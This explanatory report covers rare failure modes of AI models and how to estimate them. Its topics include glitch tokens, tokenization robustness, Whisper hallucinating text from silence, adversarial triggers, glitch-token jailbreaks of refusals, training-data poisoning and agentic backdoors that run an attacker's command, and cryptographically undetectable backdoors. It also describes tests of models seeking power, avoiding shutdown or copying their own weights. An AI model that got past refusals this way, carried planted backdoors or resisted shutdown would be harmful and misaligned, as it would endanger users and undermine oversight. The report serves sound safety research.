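The last column is the best evidence because the text is identical and only its split into tokens has changed. Complete tokens of similar rank may differ from the fragments in other ways, such as their writing system. Four of the five models did better with the new split, although it should if anything make the task harder, because the model has to reproduce more tokens in a sequence that the tokenizer would never generate.

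Command-R did slightly worse, and Jang and colleagues couldn't establish why. All its test pairs contained Hebrew, and 81 of them joined Hebrew to Korean. Jang and colleagues tried 38 Hebrew and Korean pairs on Llama 3.1, where the new cuts reduced the failures from 32 to 20. They concluded that this combination of scripts did not explain Command-R's result. But 20 out of 38 is still ten times Llama's failure rate on its own test pairs with the same kind of cut. Under-training probably explains some of the difference, since the better-trained half of Llama's vocabulary has no Hebrew tokens.

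### The same text in different pieces

A text can be split into tokens in many ways, and the number of ways grows exponentially with its length. The word " cat" might be one token, or " c" and "at", or a separate token for each character. A tokenizer always produces the same split for a given text, so the others are essentially absent from training. Models still handle most of these unfamiliar splits, and can even do better with one than with the usual split.

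In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split either at random or into single characters. All three models had been through instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests rather than just continue a text. The figures are the share of its normal score that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
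|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages slightly overstate how much ability the models kept, because guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, OLMo's score fell from 77.0 to 39.6 percent with random splits, so it kept about half its score. Guessing among four options earns about 25 percent, so OLMo kept only 28 percent of its margin over guessing. Qwen2.5 lost less than two points on the same questions.

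Unusual splits even helped with some tasks. Llama 3.1 got better at counting letters when it received them one at a time (from 66.5 to 73.5 percent), and better at choosing the right description of a piece of code (from 68.6 to 82.9 percent). The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do when they place commas, its score rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

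Base models, which have not had instruction tuning, fared much worse. When one received a recipe request split into single characters, it replied "I aam glade tio hear" and went on in that style. Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 could recognise oddly split words, repeating them correctly 91 percent of the time, about as often as the tuned version. Neither version could reliably tell an oddly split word from a misspelled one. Asked to pick the misspelling from a pair, they scored 48 and 56 percent, close to chance.

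Zheng and colleagues infer that both the base and instruction-tuned versions treat odd splits as bad spelling. A base model continues a badly spelled text with more bad spelling, whereas instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently however the request is written. The fluent answers seem to depend on a clear boundary between the request and the answer. When they tuned a small Llama model with the formatting that marks this boundary, recognisable common words made up 79 percent of its answers, compared with 7 percent when they tuned it without the formatting.

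Those results were all for English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports larger losses on six benchmarks in 27 languages. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8 percent of its score when text was split randomly and 41.0 percent when it was split into single characters. Qwen3 8B lost 11.4 and 16.1 percent, and Google's Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9 and 20.9 percent. Qwen3's English scores stayed close to normal even when the pieces were very small, but its scores in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian dropped considerably.

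The extra length of a finely split text doesn't explain much of this. When Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits within 5 percent of the normal length, most of the loss remained. The languages that suffered more tended to be those that the tokenizer already breaks into many tokens per word. But when the task was to match a sentence to its translation by comparing the model's internal states, the well-resourced European languages lost the most. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of vocabulary, amount of training text and writing system, which vary together across languages. They also left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer normally splits them almost character by character already.

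Random splits lowered the scores of larger models somewhat less. On a set of mathematics problems, they reduced the score of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by 21.1 percent and that of the 14-billion-parameter version by 16.2 percent, although the two versions had nearly the same normal scores.

People who type ordinary text into a chatbot rarely meet these splits, because the tokenizer chooses the pieces. The main exception is a prompt that stops partway through a word. The model then receives a fragment instead of the usual longer token, and gives the correct ending an unexpectedly low probability. Developers can also cause the problem by changing a tokenizer after training. Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produce glitch tokens from the tokenizers of two models, and 6 to 10 percent of the previously normal tokens then failed at least one of their tests. One of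 the edited tokenizers split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, because it had previously built the word using the glitch token "rastructure".

Average scores also don't show whether a model fails on certain texts every time. A model that keeps 93 percent of its score may be slightly less reliable on everything, or it may do well on most questions and consistently fail on a few. Jang's pairs are closer to the second pattern, and a benchmark of ordinary questions would never include them.

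### A message that points to nothing

Claude Opus 5 also seems to have confused the user's text with its own answer, though the prompt contained no odd tokens. The short message in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* refers to further text but doesn't include any, and Claude often wrote the missing text itself, as if it were the user. One reply was written as a message from someone who had stopped taking lithium and claimed to have solved AI alignment. When asked why it had written this, Claude consistently attributed the words to the user's prompt.

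Reports of how often this happens vary widely. One commenter, using Opus 5 with low or medium reasoning effort, saw it in about 70 percent of tries. Another, who used the model through OpenRouter with reasoning switched off, said the message worked almost every time. A third tried more than 30 times on Anthropic's site, claude.ai, without success, but then got it to work through Anthropic's API. Some users said the message had worked on claude.ai but later stopped working.

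The commenters must have been testing different things, because bad luck can't explain why their reports differ. If each try had a 70 percent chance of success, the probability of thirty failures in a row would be 0.3³⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁶. A website may add instructions that the user never sees, and small changes to the wording and punctuation made a large difference. One commenter compared accounts on the same subscription tier and suspected that the site sends some of them to a different version of the system. That would also explain some of the apparent patches, since users could observe only that the message no longer worked for them.

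The post's author first suspected that Claude was showing other people's prompts, which would have been a serious leak, but soon dropped the idea. The details count against it. Users could steer the result by naming the kind of text they were supposedly supplying, such as a story or a mathematical proof, though the proofs weren't very good. The supposed user's writing also contained words and punctuation typical of Claude.

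The author favors the explanation that the message makes Claude behave like a base model, which would treat an unfinished message as text to continue. This would explain the change of role and the steering. It doesn't easily explain why Claude's own mannerisms appear in the user's text, though another commenter found the writing much more human than Claude's usual style. One reply to the post suggests that some of the assistant's habits carry over into its imitation of a user. Zheng's experiments offer only an analogy, because they used a small model and garbled its spelling, but there too, removing the boundary between request and answer made the model continue in the manner of the request.

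Other commenters think the text reflects the later stages of Claude's training. Eating disorders, delusions, flattery and attempts to get round the model's rules came up repeatedly, and a developer would cover these topics in safety training. The author agreed that safety topics seemed more common than usual, but replied that people are more likely to post an alarming conversation than a recipe. The commenter who saw almost only safety topics had nearly always asked for a transcript, which may have skewed the results. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that continues text will draw on whatever training shaped it most recently. To measure the effect of the later training, someone would have to collect many unselected replies and count the topics.

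Since the tokens themselves are ordinary, the cause probably lies in how Claude works out who is speaking, as one commenter suggested.

### Silence

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, writes its transcripts token by token, as a language model does, but from a recording instead of a prompt. When nobody speaks in the recording, the correct transcript is empty, but Whisper often writes a sentence.

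Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 recordings without speech. Most were everyday sounds such as animals and machines, and the rest were artificial noise and silence. At temperature 0, Whisper produced words for 40.3 percent of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Some outputs credited a group of volunteer subtitlers, and a few were abusive. The phrases strongly suggest that Whisper learned from the captions of online videos, which may well show a credit or a farewell when nobody is speaking.

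The result also depends on the recording's length. In a smaller test with 200 recordings, Whisper invented text for 52 percent of one-second versions, 12 percent of ten-second versions and 62 percent of thirty-second versions. When a shortened or lengthened recording led to invented text, that text matched what Whisper invented for the original in less than a third of cases. The failure is repeatable with the exact same file, but it may disappear if a developer trims the recording.

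Silence and background noise can also spoil a transcript of real speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides. They detected invented text or repetitive loops in 0.3 percent of the results when each added sound lasted one second, and in 44.5 percent when it lasted thirty. Adding silence of various lengths caused these errors in 17.1 percent of cases, compared with 21.1 percent for other sounds. In a separate test, a program that detects speech and cuts out everything else reduced the rate from 21.3 to 0.2 percent. This is good evidence that the stretches without speech caused the errors.

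Nobody would call a pause a rare input. It is rare in the tests, though, because the usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate,

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript

and for a silent recording the denominator is zero. A test set chosen to suit this formula leaves out the very recordings that cause the trouble.

In ordinary use the rate is much lower than 40 percent. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found unsupported content in about 1 percent of Whisper transcriptions. Roughly 38 percent of those cases, or about one transcription in 260, were potentially harmful or misleading. Recordings with long pauses had higher rates, so speakers who hesitate a lot are more likely to have words they never said added to their transcripts.

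Even for recordings without speech, the rate of invented text varies widely between studies. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that the same large-v3 version invented text for 86.9 percent of their test recordings, more than twice the share that Barański and colleagues found. The much smaller version of Whisper did so for 72.6 percent, so the larger version did no better. Aparin, Popov and colleagues also found that the internal state of Whisper's audio-processing part contains usable information about whether Whisper is likely to invent text. Adjusting that state reduced the rates to 27.3 percent for large-v3 and 14.1 percent for the small version, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

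## When someone else chooses or plants the input

A failure that needs one particular input does little harm if almost nobody sends that input. This protection depends entirely on the input distribution D(x), which an attacker can change at will.

Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, one of them contains a certain trigger, and the model fails on 90 percent of requests with that trigger. In ordinary use the service then fails about nine times in ten days. Now someone writes a script that sends the trigger once a second. The script makes 86,400 requests a day, and about 77,800 of them fail. In general, if an attacker who always sends the input x* accounts for a share a of all requests, the overall failure rate becomes

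(1 − a) · F + a · p(x*)

where F is the failure rate in ordinary use. The script accounts for fewer than one request in 10,000, yet it raises the failure rate about 86,000 times. The new rate would be almost exactly the same if ordinary users sent the trigger only once in a trillion requests.

Lowering the average failure rate gives limited protection against an attacker. A developer who fixes 99 of every 100 failing inputs may spare ordinary users most of their failures, but an attacker who already has one of the remaining inputs can still use it. Against attackers, the fixes help only by making other failing inputs harder to find. The attacker also doesn't need an input that works every time. If an input works with probability p, the probability that it works at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An input that works 1 percent of the time therefore has a 95 percent chance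 of working at least once in 300 attempts.

When an attacker triggers a failure in their own request, it matters only if the output is useful to them, such as instructions the model should have refused to give. But an attacker can also get the trigger into someone else's request whenever a model reads web pages, emails or documents for a user, because whoever wrote that text chose part of the input.

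An attacker can get a trigger by searching for an input that already makes the model fail, or by tampering with training so that the model fails on an input the attacker chooses.

### Finding an input that already fails

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short phrases that make a model fail when added to any text. In an example from *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which builds on their work, adding one word makes a program that judges tone classify a negative passage as positive. The 2019 method used the model's internals to find changes to the phrase that would bring the output closer to the wrong answer. It changed each word separately, so longer triggers tended to be nonsense. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that a person would easily spot them, though this helps only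 where a person reads the input.

In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such triggers in four openly available chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose one short text for each model by measuring how much it changed the way the model would begin its answer, without using test scores. They then added that text, unchanged, to every question in nine benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. Scores fell by 40.2 percentage points on average, about two thirds of what the models normally achieved.

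| Model | Average change in score | Most common type of new error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −66.5 points | Answer collapses to something very short (88.0%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −45.9 points | Answer in an unusable format (62.8%) |
| Mistral 7B | −27.9 points | Long text that strays from the task (96.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −20.5 points | Well-formed but wrong answer (61.2%) |

Wu and colleagues tested the 20 highest-ranked candidates for each model, and all 80 lowered the average score, so these weaknesses don't depend on a single unusual string.

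When the researchers ran the 2019 method on the same models, scores barely changed (+0.4 points on average). This is only weak evidence that newer models resist the older triggers, because each method kept its original objective, and the 2019 method was designed to produce particular wrong outputs rather than poor performance in general. A method designed to defeat refusals lowered scores by 24.3 points. Handwritten distracting instructions lowered them by 12.1 points, but the researchers picked the most damaging instruction for each model and benchmark.

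The result for handwritten instructions raises the question of whether some of the other triggers are also instructions in disguise. The score drops both when a model follows an instruction such as "keep your answer to one word", perhaps from the wrong person, and when it breaks down on a meaningless phrase, but only the second is a malfunction. Wu and colleagues plan to share the triggers only with vetted researchers, which is sensible but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many are disguised instructions. The search also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which Wu and colleagues took from open models. They leave extending it to restricted models as an open problem.

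### Glitch tokens and unsafe output

Getting a model to answer a harmful request is more useful to most attackers than making it worse at school science. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that simple methods using glitch tokens can get models to answer such requests. Before they applied a repair, an average of 96.36 percent of outputs in their evaluation were unsafe. They also found that the effect carries over between model families and affects commercial models and moderation systems, which screen text for prohibited content. They notified nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

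If under-training is the cause, it is surprising that the effect carries over between tokenizers, because a string that forms one bad token in one vocabulary will often split into several ordinary tokens in another. Different vocabularies may share some bad entries because their developers used similar web text, or odd strings may weaken refusals even when their tokens are well trained. In the second case, cleaning up the vocabulary would not remove the risk.

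A later test, reported in *GlitchPatch*, gave a much lower figure. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of the requests, as judged by another language model that agreed with human judges 93 percent of the time. The rate fell to 6.1 percent after a repair that left the text of the requests unchanged, so the glitch tokens probably caused most of the unsafe answers.

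The two studies may have used different models, tokens or ways of counting. The way of counting alone could make a large difference. If each attempt succeeds 23.4 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twelve is about 96 percent. A figure for single attempts therefore understates what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly. Either figure is enough to show that glitch tokens can do more than produce silly replies. But attackers have many other ways of getting past refusals, so glitch tokens add to the danger only where they work better or are harder to block.

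### Meeting a failing string by accident

A rare string can also become common for one user without any attack. Suppose a company happens to name a database field with a string that occurs once in a billion requests overall. Every request its software sends about that field will contain the string. The company then has the same failure rate as someone who sends the trigger on purpose, while the provider's overall statistics hardly change.

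In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues tested this kind of everyday use with 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models. The models correctly answered 43.7 percent of questions about a named thing when its name contained a glitch token. They exactly copied 39.5 percent of texts containing a glitch token and completed 52.6 percent of code identifiers. Over 70 percent of the tokens caused a failure in at least one of the three tasks.

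Average accuracy was still only 67.8 percent after the repair, so these tasks were evidently hard for other reasons too. The results show that the trouble extends beyond artificial requests to repeat a string. How many real names cause trouble remains unknown, because the tokens came from the broad list of those that had failed at repeating, spelling or counting characters, and many entries on such a list are fragments that nobody would choose as a product name. An error in copying a field name can be worse than a strange chat reply, because another program may act on the wrong name before anyone reads it.

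### Planting a trigger in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish documents in which a chosen trigger is followed by a chosen behaviour, hoping that they end up in the training data. This is called data poisoning, and if it works, the model has a backdoor. Because the attacker already knows the trigger, only the defender has to search for it.

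Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

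They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each combination three times, making 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

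To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and for a text of N tokens it equals

exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(t))

where p(t) is the probability of each token given those before it. An increase of 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same.

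One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. The trigger's rarity may also help the attacker, because if clean text never contains the trigger, adding more of it gives the model no examples that contradict the poisoned ones. Still, in a separate experiment where Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior.

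They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour as an assistant. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour, and nobody knows how it changes for more complicated ones. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so no filter could have removed them. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

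Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a planted behaviour survives later training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. The trigger was either a rare string in text accompanying an unrelated task or an ordinary-looking kind of file path in the user's own request. The figures are the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

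| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived, and more strongly in larger models. Ordinary tests did not reveal it. After the first stage of training, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3 percent. On a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command.

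The file path is the more worrying trigger because nobody has to send it. The attacker can pick a kind of path that exists on the target's computers, and the target's own work will set off the backdoor. The agents also reacted to paths of this kind that were not in the poisoned documents. Such a trigger may be very rare across all users but routine for the organisation the attacker wants to harm.

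This attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the training data contained roughly 500,000 of them. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 with the rare string, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

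Attackers can tamper with a model's vocabulary as well as its training data. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a planted vocabulary entry that sabotages a model when developers combine that model with one that has a different vocabulary.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no efficient test can expose a poisoned model, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

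In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank checks the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The backdoored program checks whether small details of the application form a valid signature on the rest, and changes its decision if they do. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the backdoored program differs from the honest one. If one in 2¹²⁸ possible applications carried a valid signature, a bank that had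 tested a billion random applications every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have found none. The backdoor is an extreme case of a rare consistent failure, because the inputs that trigger it almost never occur by chance but work every time.

This guarantee covers only a bank that submits inputs and looks at the answers. An expert who examined the program might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a stronger construction for two simple types of model in which some internal numbers are random and stay fixed during training. The company follows the agreed method on the agreed data but draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Even with the complete model and its training data, nobody can efficiently tell the doctored numbers from properly drawn ones without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.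 For one type of model, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it amounts to finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, not that any model in use has one. It assumes a dishonest trainer who controls the model's construction. Such a trainer has much more power than an outsider who publishes documents and hopes that a developer collects them. The stronger guarantee doesn't cover large language models, because developers train nearly all of these models' internal numbers. The theorem also has little bearing on accidental failures. Nobody designed " SolidGoldMagikarp" to be hard to find, and trying every token would have found it.

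The bank may still be able to disable a backdoor it can't detect. It could add random noise to each application before the program processes it, which would spoil the secret alteration. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the alterations are, and too much noise would make the program useless. A little extra training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version of the backdoor can survive it.

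*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for backdoors planted through poisoned data. It considers an attacker who can teach a model the rule for which inputs are triggers only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. If the attacker's training succeeds with m examples, a defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. The attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

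Experiments on four language models fit this argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when a secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result matters most for triggers with endless variations, such as a style of writing, because a defender who has identified a fixed string can block it. But it depends on the defender having enough examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the model doesn't provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to collect by keeping triggers sparse. If a trigger occurs once in a billion requests and the attacker hasn't used it yet, the defender may have no examples.

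## From a test sample to billions of queries

In the earlier example of two chatbots, a test of 10,000 queries was almost certain to miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. A service that handles a billion queries will produce that failure about 100 times, so a clean test of 10,000 is no reason to think the failure won't happen.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose n tests have all passed. If the true failure rate is F and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − F)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any F that would have made a clean result less than 5 percent likely, which puts the upper bound where

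(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − F) = log 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small F, log(1 − F) is nearly equal to −F, so

F ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
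| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests, since the 99 percent bound after n failure-free tests is about 4.6/n. But lowering the bound tenfold at the same confidence level requires ten times as many failure-free tests.

The same arithmetic looks worse as a prediction. Someone who starts out thinking that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and then sees n clean tests, should put the chance that the next m queries are also clean at

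(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 clean tests, the probability of seeing no failures is about one half for the next 10,000 queries and about 1 in 100,000 for the next billion. This calculation starts from a pessimistic assumption about the failure rate, and a developer may have good reasons to expect a much lower one. In that case, most of the confidence comes from those reasons and very little from the test.

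All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model receives in real use. Ten thousand correct answers to English questions bound the failure rate only for English questions, not for pasted spreadsheets. An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by choosing the inputs. The bound also assumes that every failure is detected. If an automatic judge misses half of them, the bound doubles. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers, a million tests produce about 10,000 false alarms for people to read.

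### The same problem in aircraft

Engineers of safety-critical systems ran into these limits long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists some of the reliability targets of the time. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, not counting software faults, and a processor for urban trains had to fail with a probability below 10⁻¹² per hour. The aircraft target is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 planes in service for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. But by the rule of three, showing by testing alone that a system meets the target takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

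Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units between those two points, so nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to find the frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth finding. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

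Their other point applies directly to glitch tokens. A mechanical part usually fails because some stress was too high, so engineers can use its behavior under moderate loads to predict something about its behavior under heavy ones. Software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so passing a test on one input may reveal nothing about a similar-looking input.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, return to the argument and find that its basic message still holds. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the method of judging results could be trusted. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ each time the system has to act. They never gave such a limit, because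 it depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They object equally to people who cite their argument to defend certification without any numbers, on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate the numbers anyway. They think that if a sound analysis leaves little confidence in a system, people should know this before deploying it.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only passes and failures, but with a language model we can also estimate how likely each query is to fail. A query that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand samples and one that does so once in 10³⁰ will both usually pass. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities and use them to predict what will happen with more queries.

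Their method starts with m test queries and the elicitation probability p of each, computed directly for a specific output and otherwise estimated by sampling. They then convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which keeps the queries in the same order but spreads out the probabilities, many of which are extremely small. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ becomes −3.83 and a probability of one half becomes 0.37.

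Only the ten highest scores matter from here on. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the i-th highest of m scores gives an estimate of i/m for that share. The method fits a straight line through the ten points,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

and extends it. Among n queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

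Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and exp(−exp(−Q(n))) turns this score back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶, the tenth highest is 10⁻¹², and the eight in between fall neatly on the line. The two end points have scores of −2.63 and −3.32, and the logarithms of their shares are −6.91 and −4.61. The line through them has a = −3.32 and b = −15.63. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so

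Q = −(11.51 − 15.63) / (−3.32) = −1.24

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03. The developer has never seen the behaviour, yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce it about 3 times in 100.

In this example, every tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, from 10⁻⁶ at 1,000 queries to 10⁻³ at 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁵ at 100,000. If this pattern continues, about one query in 21 million should produce the behaviour more often than not.

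The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form called Gumbel, in which the chance of exceeding ψ is

1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

for some constants μ and β. When ψ is large this is close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line in ψ. They justify the choice of Gumbel partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training, which is suggestive but no proof. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on how well it predicts.

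### How accurate the forecasts were

To study harmful instructions, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. The researchers drew small test sets from these prompts and compared the forecasts with what happened on larger sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because this takes little compute.

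To test for misaligned actions, the researchers wrote 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. Here they varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model), generating about 100,000 versions.

The comparison method fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries, which assumes that −log p is log-normally distributed. Its forecast therefore depends mostly on ordinary queries. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

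| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful instructions: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of queries above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

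The fit to the ten highest scores did better than the log-normal fit in every comparison in the table, though the two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues averaged over groups of ten multiple-choice questions. It also made fewer dangerous mistakes, underestimating the highest probability for harmful instructions 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit.

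An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which looks poor beside the other headline results. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72 percent covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that a miss of this size, such as mistaking 10⁻³⁰ for 10⁻²⁶, would not change anyone's decision.

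A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would want to know. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key information. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had reached an elicitation probability of one half but a later query did, the forecast gave warning 75 percent of the time.

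The forecasts covered at most about 900 times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice as far on a logarithmic plot as anything Jones and colleagues could check, though they suggest that going further needs only a little more extrapolation on such a plot. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source, so the experiments don't show what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. One way to address this is to keep forecasting after release, using queries that people have actually sent.

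### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (ICML 2026), Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the forecasting errors come from. The method's forecasts are too high on average, even if the tail is perfectly straight and the tests are a fair sample. When the test is one hundredth the size of the deployment, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. When the test is one thousandth the size, that figure rises to 9.6. A million simulated forecasts per setting agreed closely with the theory.

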